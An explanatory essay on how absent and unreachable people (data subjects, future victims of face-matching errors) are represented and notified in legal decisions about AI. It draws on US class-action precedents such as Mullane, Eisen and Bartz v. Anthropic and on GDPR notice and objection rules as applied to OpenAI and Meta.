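# Representing People Who Cannot Be Individually Notified in Decisions About AI

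## Who cannot be notified, and what it means to decide for them

Companies train AI systems on text, photographs and other records from millions of people. Most of those people never agreed to this, and many have never heard of the company. Once a system is in use, it also affects people who had nothing to do with its training, such as a man whom face-matching software wrongly identifies as a shoplifter, or a child born after the system's release. Usually the developer, and sometimes a regulator or a court, decides what happens to all of these people in their absence.

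Courts faced this problem long before AI. A judge ruling on a defective product cannot wait for every buyer to appear, so judges and legislators worked out conditions under which a lawsuit conducted by a few people can bind others who took no part. The best-known arrangement is the American class action. It is the natural place to start because its rules are explicit about what absent people lose and what they get in exchange.

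### How a class action works

By default, an American lawsuit binds only the people named in it, but a class action is an exception. *Class Action Lawsuits*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service primer for Congress, explains that one person, the class representative, sues for themselves and for everyone in a similar position. The others, called absent class members, are not formally parties to the case and rarely steer it, but the result binds them whether they win or lose.

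The usual justification for combining claims is that each is too small to bring alone. If a company wrongs a million customers and each loses $30, almost nobody will sue, and the company keeps $30 million. If the claims are combined, a lawyer has a good reason to take the case. The defendant also benefits, because one result ends the matter with everybody.

After the complaint is filed, a judge must certify the class before the case can bind its members. To get the class certified, the representative has to prove four things. The members must be too numerous to join the suit one by one (more than 40 is generally enough). They must share a question of law or fact. The representative's own claim must be typical of theirs. And the representative and the lawyers must be fit to protect everyone else's interests, which lawyers call adequate representation. The case must also fit one of three types.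 Most claims for money fall under the type that includes every member who doesn't opt out. The other two cover such things as claims on a limited pot of money, or requests for an order to stop doing something to the whole group, and their members generally have no right to leave.

In Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts (1985), the US Supreme Court set out what the Constitution requires in class actions for money. Phillips had held back gas royalties and later paid them without interest. Three royalty owners sued in Kansas on behalf of some 33,000 owners, whose claims averaged about $100. Each member was to be sent a letter by first-class mail. About 3,400 people returned the form asking to leave the class. The letter could not reach another 1,500, who were also excluded from the final class, so the judgment did not bind them. The Court approved the procedure and held that absent members must get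 notice, a chance to take part, a chance to opt out and adequate representation throughout, but that an absent member "is not required to do anything".

Very few class actions reach a trial. The lawyers negotiate a settlement, members may object to it, and after a hearing the judge may approve it only if it is found to be "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The defendant cares most about the release, which ends the group's right to sue over stated matters. A release can cover claims that nobody raised in the complaint, if they rest on the same facts. Once approved, it binds every member who did not leave the group, including those who had no right to leave.

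Even if the settlement is good, an absent class member loses the choice of whether to sue. Outside a class action, the owner of a legal claim makes that choice. *Due Process, Class Action Opt Outs, and the Right Not to Sue* points out that a class action gives it to the representative and the lawyers, and that some people would have preferred that nobody sue. Members also don't usually pick the person who speaks for them. The Congressional Research Service quotes a federal appeals court as saying that the lawyers typically choose the named plaintiffs and have their own financial interest in the fee.

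### Four kinds of unreachable people

"Unreachable" covers several different problems, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

Some people, like the 1,500 royalty owners in Kansas, cannot be sent a notice because their names are known but their addresses are not. Searching directories or asking a trade association for its list can reduce their number, but some usually remain unfound. The familiar example in publishing is the "orphan work", a book still under copyright whose owner nobody can find. Such owners may also want different things from owners who are easy to find. The Laboratorium's *Google Books Settlement, 2008-2011* (2011), a commentary by the law professor James Grimmelmann, lists the split between these two kinds of owners among the serious divisions within one group of copyright owners.

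Other people cannot be notified because nobody can identify them. A court can describe them exactly ("everyone who bought this coffee in March") without anyone being able to list them. American law still allows a class judgment to bind people whose identities neither the court nor the parties can know, but the federal appeals courts disagree about when to certify such a class. Some, including the Third and Eleventh Circuits, require a workable way to find out who belongs to it. Others, including the Second, Seventh and Ninth, require only a clear definition with objective criteria. The disagreement matters in AI cases because the developer may hold the only records that could turn the description into a list. In the litigation over Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches, the class included everyone in the United States whose biometric data is or was in the company's database (Judge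 Hamilton, 2026, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*). Nobody outside the company could compile that list. Under the stricter test, a developer that kept poor records of where its data came from might be harder to sue, which seems backwards.

Other people do not know that they are affected. They have no reason to think that a newspaper notice about "persons whose images appear in the dataset" concerns them. Their names and email addresses may be on file, in which case whoever holds the file could tell them by sending each person a message.

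The last two groups are people who have not yet been harmed and people who have not yet been born. Any injury to either group lies in the future. People who have already been exposed to the cause of the harm can read a letter, but they would have to put a value on an injury they may never suffer. No amount of searching or plain wording can get notice to people who do not yet exist.

The kinds overlap. One person can be hard to identify, unaware of the matter and not yet harmed, so identifying them still leaves the other two problems.

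### A hypothetical: photographs of 100 million people

A hypothetical case helps to distinguish these problems. A developer trains a face-matching model on photographs of 100 million people. It has email addresses for 20 million of them. Another 50 million could be identified by someone who knew them, but the developer has no address for them. The remaining 30 million appear in the background of other people's pictures, and hardly any could guess that those pictures exist. The model will later wrongly match people outside this group of 100 million to photographs of someone else. Some of those people are adults now and have no idea that the model concerns them, while others are not yet born.

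At this scale, the Kansas solution would exclude most of the class. Leaving out everyone the letter could not reach removed under 5 percent of that class's original members, and the US Supreme Court took the exclusions as a sign that the procedure was more than a formality. Here, the same rule would remove at least 80 million of the 100 million people. They would keep their right to sue, which few of them will ever use, but they would get no payment, and the developer would settle with only a fifth of the people in its dataset. If the 80 million were kept in, they would lose their claims in a case that most of them never heard about. Neither result is attractive, and both concern only the people in the photographs, while the people the model will wrongly match may not be in the dataset at all.

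### Closing claims and permitting conduct

If the developer wants to settle, it might ask the group to give up claims over photographs it has already copied. Or it might ask for permission to release the model, train the next one on the same pictures and sell the results for years. Settling the claims puts a price on past conduct, whereas the permission works as a licence for future conduct, and the people it harms may not have been born when someone granted it.

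The distinction between past and future conduct is easy to confuse with the one between present and future injuries. *Future Conduct and the Limits of Class-Action Settlements* (Grimmelmann, 2013) separates them. A worker who breathed in a toxic dust ten years ago and falls ill ten years from now has a future claim, but the defendant's conduct is over. A future-conduct release covers things the defendant has not yet done. In Grimmelmann's example, a soup company sells one bad batch that gives its customers a day of food poisoning. It settles by paying those who fell ill, and in return the whole class of customers releases it from liability for its past and future conduct. The settlement creates no conflict between people already ill and people who will fall ill later from the same batch, because that batch has already done nearly all its harm. It is still a bad settlement, because the payments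 are based on an upset stomach and the next batch might carry botulism. Worse, the release gives the company less reason to be careful.

Most court procedure exists to close claims, as the questions a judge asks about a settlement show. In *The Authors Guild et al. v. Google Inc*, Judge Chin (2011) lists the questions that federal courts in New York customarily consider, including the risks of establishing liability and damages, the stage that the evidence has reached, and how the offer compares with the best possible recovery. Answering each of these requires a past event that the parties can investigate. There is little to say in answer about a model that nobody has released, because the number of wrongful matches depends on who buys it and what they use it for.

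The case before Chin is the closest precedent for a licence to train. Google had scanned more than 12 million books, millions of them still under copyright, and showed short "snippets" in search results. Authors and publishers sued. The proposed settlement would have paid for the past scanning, but it would also have let Google sell subscriptions to the whole database, sell online access to entire books, and display out-of-print books unless the owner told it to stop. An independent "Unclaimed Works Fiduciary" would have taken certain decisions, including some about prices, for owners who never came forward. Grimmelmann calculated that the agreement would have covered the books of an author who died in 2050 until 2120. Chin refused to approve the settlement because, in his view, a lawsuit about scanning and snippets could not be used to set up "a forward-looking business arrangement" that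 gave Google rights over whole books without their owners' permission.

The line is not absolute. Five months later, a federal appeals court rejected another copyright settlement, *Literary Works*, because of how the class was represented. That settlement would also have let the defendants sell access to complete works, and according to The Laboratorium's *A Brief Note on Future Infringement* (2011), the court would otherwise have allowed its release of claims over future infringements. Courts also approve agreements about future behaviour in discrimination cases. Chin distinguished those agreements from Google's because they repair the wrong the suit was about, while Google's would have created a new business.

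Grimmelmann proposes sorting these cases by a rule that a settlement may release claims about future conduct only if the class could have lost the same claims in litigation. Under this rule, the Google settlement should not have given Google the right to sell whole books, because winning a trial over scanning and snippets would not have given it that right. In the photograph case, the rule would stop a suit about copying from becoming a licence for every later use of the model, but it would not determine whether the model should be released. Recent AI settlements have mostly been limited to past conduct. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), in Bartz v. Anthropic, copyright owners gave up claims over the AI company's past copying of their books but kept claims about past outputs and about any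 conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Hamilton noted that face searches both threaten privacy and help solve crimes, and left it to the political branches to weigh the two.

### Authorisation beforehand, accountability afterwards

Whoever makes the decision, in court or out of it, will probably claim to represent the people affected. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin's short definition of representing people is to "make present again". She also distinguishes several views of representation, in an analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* treats as the common starting point. The most formal view has two tests, authorisation and accountability. Authorisation concerns how the representative got the position, for instance by election or appointment. Accountability concerns whether the people represented can punish the representative afterwards, or at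 least get a response.

People who cannot be reached can neither appoint a representative nor object to the result when it would matter. The 30 million people in the background of the photographs do not know there is a decision in which they need representing, so they will not appoint anyone or complain about the result. Someone whose address turns up later, or who later suffers a wrongful match, may then be able to object, but by that time the release may have ended the claim or the model may have been on sale for years. The delay is longer for people not yet born, because those who made the decision may be dead by the time they can object.

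In a class action, a judge stands in for the absent members by certifying the representative at the start and reviewing the settlement at the end. Whether that is enough depends on what one wants from accountability, which the political scientist Jane Mansbridge says can mean either the power to punish or the duty to give an account. A representative can give the judge an account, but the absent members still cannot ask questions about it. Mansbridge also describes an alternative to watching representatives closely, which is to select people who already have their own reasons to do what the represented would want. The requirement that a class representative have a typical claim works in much the same way, since a representative who pursues their own interest should also serve everyone else's. The weakness is that lawyers usually choose the representative in a class action, whereas Mansbridge's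 model leaves that choice to the represented.

The tests are also limited because neither sets a standard for how well the representative behaves. A properly appointed representative who answers every question may still strike a poor bargain, while someone nobody appointed may do the job well. *Self-Authorized Representatives* (Montanaro, 2008) examines people who claim to speak for others without formal authorisation from them or accountability to them. Anyone who offers to speak for the people in the photographs, whether a campaign group or the developer's own ethics staff, starts out in that position. Any assessment of them therefore has to rely more on what they do, which raises the question of how anyone would judge it.

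One old answer is to represent an interest instead of particular people. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, attributes this view to the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, for whom an interest had an "objective, impersonal, unattached reality". On that view, someone could argue today for the interest in not being wrongly matched without being able to name anyone who will have it. It is harder to settle how much of that interest to give up in return for a payment to the 20 million people with email addresses, because those who will be harmed cannot yet say what they would accept.

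## What counts as enough notice

In the photograph case, the developer could email 20 million people today. In an American court, its duty to notify the other 80 million depends on a standard the Supreme Court set in 1950 in a dispute about small trusts. That standard is strict for people whose addresses are on file and surprisingly lenient for everyone else.

### Mullane and the newspaper advertisement

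A trust is money that one party, often a bank, manages for other people, the beneficiaries. By the 1940s, American banks found small trusts too expensive to manage one at a time. New York, like about thirty other states, let a bank pool many of them into one fund. The bank had to submit its accounts to a court about every three years. Once the court approved them, nobody with an interest in any of the trusts could sue over how the bank had managed the fund during that period.

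The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950) concerned the first accounts of one such fund, which held 113 trusts and nearly $3 million. The bank used publication notice, an announcement to the public at large, to tell the beneficiaries about the case. The advertisement ran in a local newspaper once a week for four weeks and listed the trusts but none of the beneficiaries, some of whom lived outside New York. The New York court also appointed two guardians for people who did not appear. Kenneth Mullane represented everyone with an interest in the fund's income, and James Vaughan everyone with an interest in the principal, the capital that the trusts would eventually pay out. No beneficiary came forward. Mullane objected that the advertisement was not enough to take away his clients' rights, but he lost in every New York court.

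He won in the Supreme Court, at least for some of his clients. Justice Jackson's opinion started from what the beneficiaries could lose. They could lose any claim against the bank for mismanagement, and they could lose money, since the fund might have to pay the fees of someone who fought a pointless case in their names without their knowledge. So appointing a representative was itself a reason to tell them.

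Under Jackson's test, notice must be "reasonably calculated" to tell the people affected about the case in time for them to object. The method must be one that somebody "desirous of actually informing the absentee" might choose. A bank that wanted to reach its customers would write to them, as this bank had done when each trust joined the fund, rather than advertise in small type in the back pages of a newspaper. The advertisement was therefore inadequate for beneficiaries whose names and addresses the bank had, and the bank owed them at least an ordinary letter.

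Jackson considered an older justification for notice by publication and rejected it for this case. If a court seizes a ship, the owner will probably hear of it from whoever is looking after the ship, and a newspaper notice is only a supplement. But the bank was looking after these beneficiaries' property, and it was also their opponent. Nobody expected the guardians to contact them either. An AI developer with the only records of who is in its dataset is in much the same position as the bank, because it benefits if those people never find out.

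The same advertisement was good enough for everyone else with an interest in the fund. Some beneficiaries could not be found even with due diligence. Jackson accepted that publication would probably never reach them, but no available alternative was much more likely to. Others had interests that were "conjectural or future", such as a relative who would inherit only if somebody else died first. The bank could have traced some of these people by investigating. The Court did not require this, because there were a great many of them, their circumstances kept changing, and the cost might have used up the savings that pooling was supposed to produce.

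Failing to write to people nobody can find is excused because writing to them is impossible. Failing to write to the future beneficiaries is excused mostly because of the cost, weighed against interests that Jackson called "so remote as to be ephemeral". I would not expect the cost excuse to carry over easily to AI. Someone whom the photograph model will one day wrongly identify as a thief also has a future interest, but that person could be arrested, which is a substantial harm.

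The LPE Project's *LPE 101 Mullane Financialization and Procedural Pliability* argues that the ruling helped the financial sector grow, because relaxed notice protected banks from lawsuits. Common trust funds held $425 million in 1950 and $3.5 billion about a decade later. Other things presumably contributed to that growth, but companies do have an incentive to give less notice, since the less they spend on it, the more cheaply they can close off claims.

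### When telling most people protects the rest

Even a letter may not arrive. The Court accepted that risk because each beneficiary's interest was "identical with that of a class". Any mismanagement of the fund by the bank would hurt all the beneficiaries, so one person's successful objection would help them all. If notice reached most of the people who might want to object, it would therefore probably protect the people it missed.

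This is the most useful argument in the case for anyone deciding on behalf of people who cannot be told, because it offers those people some protection without their knowledge. It works only if the people who get the letter want the same thing as the people who don't, and even in Mullane that is doubtful. The addresses the Court discussed belonged to people drawing income from the fund. Theft or carelessness by the bank would hurt both them and the people waiting for the capital. But an investment that pays well now and loses value later benefits the people drawing income and harms the people waiting. Leubsdorf (2015) traced the history of the case in *Unmasking Mullane* and found that the ruling "glossed over" such conflicts.

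The argument also assumes that whoever responds will help the others. An objection can do that, because a judge who rejects a bad settlement rejects it for everybody. But in a modern class action for money, a well-informed member who dislikes the deal can opt out instead, which helps only that member and leaves the people who never received notice with one fewer potential objector.

Finally, the reason the notice missed someone matters. If the post office loses one letter in ten at random, the nine people who got theirs can fairly represent the tenth. In the photograph case, the 20 million people with email addresses are probably account holders who uploaded pictures, while the strangers in the background may never have used the service. An account holder might accept a small payment and carry on, but a stranger might care only about getting the picture deleted. The people whom the model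 will wrongly match may have an interest that nobody on the mailing list shares.

### Eisen and the cost of a letter

In 1966, a revision of the federal class action rule expanded the groups that could sue together. *Reorienting the Process Due* (Resnik, 2017) explains that the revision built on the approval in Mullane of binding absent people across the country. Eight years later, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge could save on postage by mailing notice to only some members of a class.

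The plaintiff, Eisen, had traded shares in "odd lots" of fewer than a hundred. He accused the two firms that handled 99 percent of such trades of overcharging. His own stake was $70, and the class had about six million members. Computer records could supply names and addresses for some 2.25 million of them, and writing to those members would cost $225,000 at 10 cents a letter.

The trial judge devised a cheaper plan. Letters would go to brokerage firms, banks with large trust departments, about 2,000 people who had made ten or more trades, and 5,000 others picked at random. Newspaper advertisements would cover the rest. The plan cost about $21,720, and the judge told the defendants to pay 90 percent of it after finding that Eisen would more than likely win. This was a rather clever application of Mullane's reasoning, since the heaviest traders had the most reason to object and the random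 sample would resemble everyone else.

In *Eisen v. Carlisle & Jacquelin et al* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both the plan and the division of costs. The rule required individual notice, a message sent to a particular person, for every class member who could be identified with reasonable effort. Eisen argued that letters were pointless because nobody would leave the class to sue over so little. The Court replied that each member was still entitled to the choice. Eisen also argued that adequate representation was what mattered. The Court answered that the rule required both notice and adequate representation, and that by Eisen's reasoning nobody would need any notice at all. As the plaintiff, Eisen had to pay for the letters, which he had always refused to do.

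The result is hard to like because a requirement meant to protect absent members stopped the only lawsuit likely to get them any money. The best defence of it is that the alternative lets lawyers and judges decide who is worth notifying. The Court relied on the wording of the rule rather than the Constitution, so a legislature designing a procedure for AI could still consider something like the random sample.

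In class actions for money, Rule 23(c)(2)(B) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* still requires the court to direct "the best notice that is practicable under the circumstances", including individual notice to everyone identifiable through reasonable effort, in plain language. Since December 2018, the rule has expressly allowed notice by "United States mail, electronic means, or other appropriate means". The National Consumer Law Center notes in *December 1 New Rules Alter Class Action Notices Settlements and Objections* that the rule had never mentioned electronic notice before and still prescribes no single method. According to Bloomberg Law's *Modern Notice Requirements Through the Lens of Eisen and Mullane*, the drafting committee warned in its notes on the 2016 draft that electronic notice might not suit every case.

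None of this is mandatory when a class asks only for an order to do something or stop doing it. In that case the court "may direct appropriate notice", so the judge decides. A suit to make a developer delete a model could therefore bind millions of people who received no letter and had no right to leave the class, even though deletion would probably affect more people than a payment would.

### Reach, understanding and response

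Email avoids most of the postage cost that ended Eisen's case, but the notices must also reach people. Reach is the share of a group to whom a notice was delivered or shown, whether or not they read it. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, advises judges in its *Judges’ Class Action Notice and Claims Process Checklist and Plain Language Guide* (2010) that a reach of 70 to 95 percent is reasonable. The median reach in a sample of approved plans was 87 percent.

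That range does not measure how many people knew about a case. The checklist has separate questions about whether a notice will catch people's attention and whether they will understand it and can easily act on it. Under the checklist, post is preferable to email, because the postal service forwards letters to people who move, while a valid email can get lost among spam. The checklist also warns that audience figures for internet advertising are often inflated, since a website's total "impressions" do not show how many people will see one advertisement on one of its pages.

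The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) suggests that many delivered notices are never read or acted on. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, collected data on 149 settlements from seven firms that administer them. Only about 13 percent of notices came back as undeliverable, but in the ten settlements with usable data on email opening, recipients opened 14 percent of the emails sent. Where people had to file a claim, the median claims rate (the share of those entitled to a payment who ask for it) was 9 percent, and the average weighted by the number of people notified was 4 percent.

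Claims rates averaged about 10 percent for full notice packets sent by post, 6 percent for postcards and 3 percent for email. The FTC cautions that the difference doesn't prove that paper works better, because companies that send packets may have better records or closer relationships with their customers.

The FTC tested understanding by showing mock settlement emails to an internet panel. From the inbox alone, 38 percent of respondents understood what the email was about. Of those shown the email itself, 49 percent did, and about 41 percent understood what they had to do to get a refund. Mentioning the class action in the subject line made the purpose clearer but also made people less willing to open the message. The panel was not a random sample, so the exact percentages call for some caution, but a notice is inadequate if half its readers misunderstand what it is about.

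Very few people respond to a notice except to file a claim. In the FTC's settlements, about one recipient in 10,000 opted out and about three in a million objected. Mullane's reasoning requires only one good objection, so these numbers don't refute it, but they suggest that a judge should not count on receiving one.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The Bartz settlement did far better than you would expect from these figures. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) recounts the judge's earlier ruling that training language models on the named authors' books was fair use, but that building a central library out of pirated copies was not, at least on the evidence so far. The company agreed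 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each work before costs and fees, and to destroy the pirated files. So the settlement mainly made Anthropic pay for piracy, and did not establish that companies must ask authors before training on their books.

The class consisted of the people and companies that owned the right to reproduce a book on an agreed "Works List" of 482,460 titles. Each book needed an ISBN (the standard book number) or Amazon's equivalent, the ASIN. It also needed a US copyright registration made within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

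These conditions helped to prove the case and also made it possible to find the owners. A book number leads to a registration, which gives the owner's name. The judge observed that owners have good reasons to keep their registrations up to date. The administrator added contact details from authors' associations, more than 170 publishers, commercial databases and web searches. It then sent letters in envelopes marked as coming from the court, followed by emails and reminders, and ran advertisements that appeared about 100 million times.

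The plan also used each response to find more people. Anyone who claimed or opted out had to name any other owners they readily knew of, and the administrator would contact those owners. If an approved claim showed that several people were due money, each would get a cheque, including those who had never filed a claim. This is a sensible way to protect absent people, though it depends on co-owners knowing each other.

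Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The court found that notices had been sent and not returned for 99.5 percent of the listed works. Those notices went to 506,194 of 594,945 potential class members, or 85 percent. The lower figure is still within the Federal Judicial Center's range, but a book can count as reached even if one of its authors has heard nothing.

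By 16 April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 percent of the list. This is an exceptionally high rate, though it is not directly comparable with the FTC's rates, which count people notified rather than works. The plaintiffs' draft of the approval order, *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), put the figure at about 54 percent on 19 March, more than five weeks after the deadline for leaving the class. Owners therefore claimed over a third of the listed works when it was too late to leave the class. Some had no doubt decided earlier and were slow with the form. Others may not have paid attention until their only remaining choice was whether to take the money.

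The settlement drew 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works, and 54 objections or comments. A handful of people tried to opt out after the 9 February deadline. One was Esquivel, a Spanish-speaking author in Mexico, who heard about the settlement from a friend on 10 February. She could not understand the notice and said that nobody had provided a Spanish translation. She spoke to a lawyer two days later, but a stroke delayed her request until 30 March. Her nephew and co-author, Castells, said he had never received the notice and had learned of the case from her. The judge let both opt out but refused the other late requests, including one from a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer. The administrator had posted three notices to the lawyer's address.

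Those decisions seem fair, but they show how much depended on luck. Esquivel got out because a friend mentioned the case and she found a lawyer almost immediately. An author with the same language problem and no such friend would have been bound. The Federal Judicial Center had advised judges to consider notice in other languages, and the *Important Documents* page on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed a French version of the agreement.

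Owners whose books were not on the list got no money and gave up no claims. Several asked the judge to add their works, but she refused, noting that they could still sue. According to the earlier opinion, if a book met the definition but was missing from the list, its owner might get no letter and it would be unclear whether the claim had survived. The class was limited to listed works to prevent this, but it still included the owners of more than 2,300 listed works for which no notice was successfully delivered. In the Kansas royalty case, by contrast, people whose letters came back were left out of the class.

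The narrow release limited what people lost if the notice didn't reach them. An author who never heard of the settlement lost a claim over old copying but could still sue over a model's output or anything Anthropic did later.

### Scraped data has no register

The method that worked for books depends on records that mostly don't exist for the open web. A forum post written under a nickname in 2012 has no ISBN, and its writer had no reason to register it. The developer may have the text and the address of the page. The forum may have had an email address for the writer, but that helps only if the forum still exists and the writer still uses the account. People who are mentioned in a post or appear in a photograph may never have had an account there. The FTC found that even in ordinary consumer cases, defendants often have contact details for only a small portion of the people affected, or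 for none.

To build the missing register, a developer would have to attach names and addresses to the faces of the 50 million people in the photograph case who are identifiable but have no known address. Many of them would object to that more than to the original copying. The Bartz website let authors search the list by title. A similar website that searched by face would require visitors to upload a picture of themselves, and one that searched by name could let anyone find out who was in the dataset.

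Cost is another obstacle. The Bartz administrator expected to spend about $15 million on the whole job, or roughly $25 for each person it wrote to. That is affordable when a book brings in $3,000, but it would be absurd to spend as much per person if each person in a photograph were due $5.

Most of these people can be reached only by publication notice. The Federal Judicial Center advises judges to reconsider a class definition if even a well-written notice would leave people unsure whether they belong to the class. A notice addressed to "everyone whose writing was publicly available online before 2025" would fail that test almost completely, because it would include nearly everybody who has used the web without telling any of them whether the developer had copied their work.

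## Public announcements before training, and whether silence is consent

A developer that can't write to most of the people in its dataset can still announce its plans publicly and let people refuse. The notices in Mullane and Bartz warned people that they were about to lose a claim over something a bank or a company had already done. Silence matters more when the announcement comes before training, because the developer treats the lack of objections as a reason to do something new.

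American class actions rarely deal with that situation, but European data protection law does constantly. Under its main statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), silence is not consent. However, companies can often use personal data without consent, and AI developers now rely heavily on public announcements to justify doing so.

### Articles 14 and 21 of the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of several. The regulation's preamble rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent, so a developer that has scraped the web cannot claim that everyone whose data it collected agreed. Developers often rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6 instead. This requires that the company have a lawful purpose and need the data for it, and that the interests of the people concerned not outweigh that purpose.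 The company makes this assessment itself, though a regulator may check it later.

Even when silence does not count as consent, it can affect how interests are weighed. If a company tells people about its plans and few of them object, it can argue that the plans neither surprise nor harm them much.

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when a company gets personal data from somewhere other than the person it is about, as with nearly all scraped data. Within a month at most, the company must tell each person who it is, what kinds of data it holds, where the data came from, what it will do with the data and on what legal basis, and what rights the person has. The company is exempt if this "proves impossible or would involve a disproportionate effort", but it must then protect people in other ways, including by making the information public. The preamble lists the number of people, the age of the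 data and any safeguards as factors in deciding whether the exemption applies.

Article 14's compromise is close to the one in Mullane, except that in Mullane a judge decided who was too hard to reach, and a guardian argued on their behalf. Under Article 14, the company itself decides how much effort to put into notifying people, and nobody speaks for those it leaves out unless a regulator or a campaign group takes an interest.

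The developer in the photograph case would struggle to argue that emailing the 20 million people whose addresses it has is disproportionate. For the other 80 million, a public notice would probably be enough. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company does not have to collect extra information about people merely to comply with the regulation, so the developer would not have to identify 50 million faces to write to those people.

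Article 21 gives people a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests. If someone objects, the company must stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests. The right is absolute for direct marketing, but in other cases the objection must rest on "grounds relating to his or her particular situation". Someone who just doesn't want to help build AI may not have such grounds, although a company can choose to accept the objection anyway. The company must also tell people about the right by the time it first communicates with them, but it never communicates with most of the people in a scraped dataset.

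### The Italian campaign that never ran

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tried to make a developer do more than post a notice on its website. In March 2023, it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on conditions that Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out. OpenAI had to publish an explanation of its training for both users and non-users, and give both groups a way to object. By 15 May, it also had to run a campaign in newspapers and on radio, television and the internet, telling people that it had probably collected their data for training. OpenAI had to agree the campaign's content with the Garante beforehand.

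On the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported that an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had appeared in the newspaper La Repubblica. OpenAI had also bought space in that day's print editions of La Repubblica and La Stampa, put up a web page, and started work on a video. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it, and asked for a plan that could reach the people whose data had probably gone into the training. OpenAI then offered messages on national radio and television. The Garante found the newspaper and television plans disappointing and doubted that they would reach enough people.

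Its final order, adopted on 2 November 2024 and announced in December, fined OpenAI €15 million, including €5.68 million for failing to run a proper campaign. OpenAI also had to run a new six-month campaign in all the main Italian media, explaining how it collected data from users and non-users and how people could object or have their data erased.

The Garante counted 1.8 million monthly ChatGPT users in Italy in March 2023 but thought the training might have involved data about the entire population. It described non-users' expectations that their data would be used this way as "practically non-existent". If that is right, a developer can't treat the lack of complaints before the campaign as a sign that people accepted the training.

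Even a perfect campaign would have come late, because OpenAI had already trained the models behind ChatGPT when the Garante first intervened. OpenAI did not have to run the campaign. Its appeal automatically suspended it, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole order because the wrong authority had issued it. Under the GDPR, a company deals with the regulator in the country of its main European office on cross-border matters. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish office on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, and the judge held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland at that point.

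The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had a legal basis for the training or whether its notices were adequate. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, presumes the Irish regulator will now take up those questions. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling by legal scholars, doubts that it can. OpenAI's conduct around the launch ended before the company had an Irish office, so the Irish regulator may have no power over it either. The people in the training data would then have a right to be told, but no regulator could enforce it for that period.

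### Meta's announcement and the regulators' guidance

Meta's announcement of its plan to train on Europeans' posts is a better example of advance notice. The company had paused the plan in 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. On 14 April 2025, it announced that it would train on adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram and on people's conversations with its AI assistant. It notified account holders in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form, and said it would honour every objection. Training began on 27 May, about six weeks after the announcement.

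The Irish regulator did not block the plan. It listed the clearer notices, the simpler form and the longer warning period among Meta's improvements, and asked for a report in October on how well the safeguards were working. A German consumer organisation went to court to stop the training and lost.

Six weeks is a reasonable time for someone who uses Facebook every day, but the process works less well for people who appear in other people's posts. Meta has told users that even if it accepts their objection, it may still process information about them, for example if they appear in a picture that someone else shares. A person without an account received no in-app notice and may not know that a friend's holiday photograph of them is public.

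In 2025 the French authority, the CNIL, published guidance on AI training that broadly supports this kind of procedure. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, a developer may publish a general notice on its website. A developer that used very many sources may describe them by category. The CNIL recommends leaving a reasonable time between informing people and training the model, and suggests letting people object beforehand without giving reasons.

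The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, took a similar position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It suggested media campaigns and email as ways to inform people, and an unconditional opt-out as a safeguard. It also warned that a sentence in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean that people expect their data to go into a model. Another factor is whether people know that their data is online at all, and most of the 30 million strangers in the background of the photographs don't.

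### Proposals to change the rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One of them, Article 88c, would have recognised AI development and operation as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have had to weigh people's interests and offer an unconditional right to object.

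Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes a compromise text of 15 April 2026 in which the member states explicitly opposed the new article. On 21 October 2026, however, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that includes the article, renumbered as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that many developers already rely on legitimate interests, and that the amendment would settle the legal dispute over this practice.

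None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and the institutions must then negotiate a common text. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. Until the institutions agree, the existing versions of Articles 14 and 21 apply.

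CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) counts the Commission's clause as a gain because legal uncertainty has held back European developers. The privacy group noyb sees it as a gift to large American companies. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the Council's version refers only to the right to object and the duty to organise compliance, which already apply. If noyb is right, the Council has dropped the unconditional right to object. That seems to hurt absent people more than the clause itself does, since developers already rely on legitimate interests, while a right to refuse without giving reasons would have been new.

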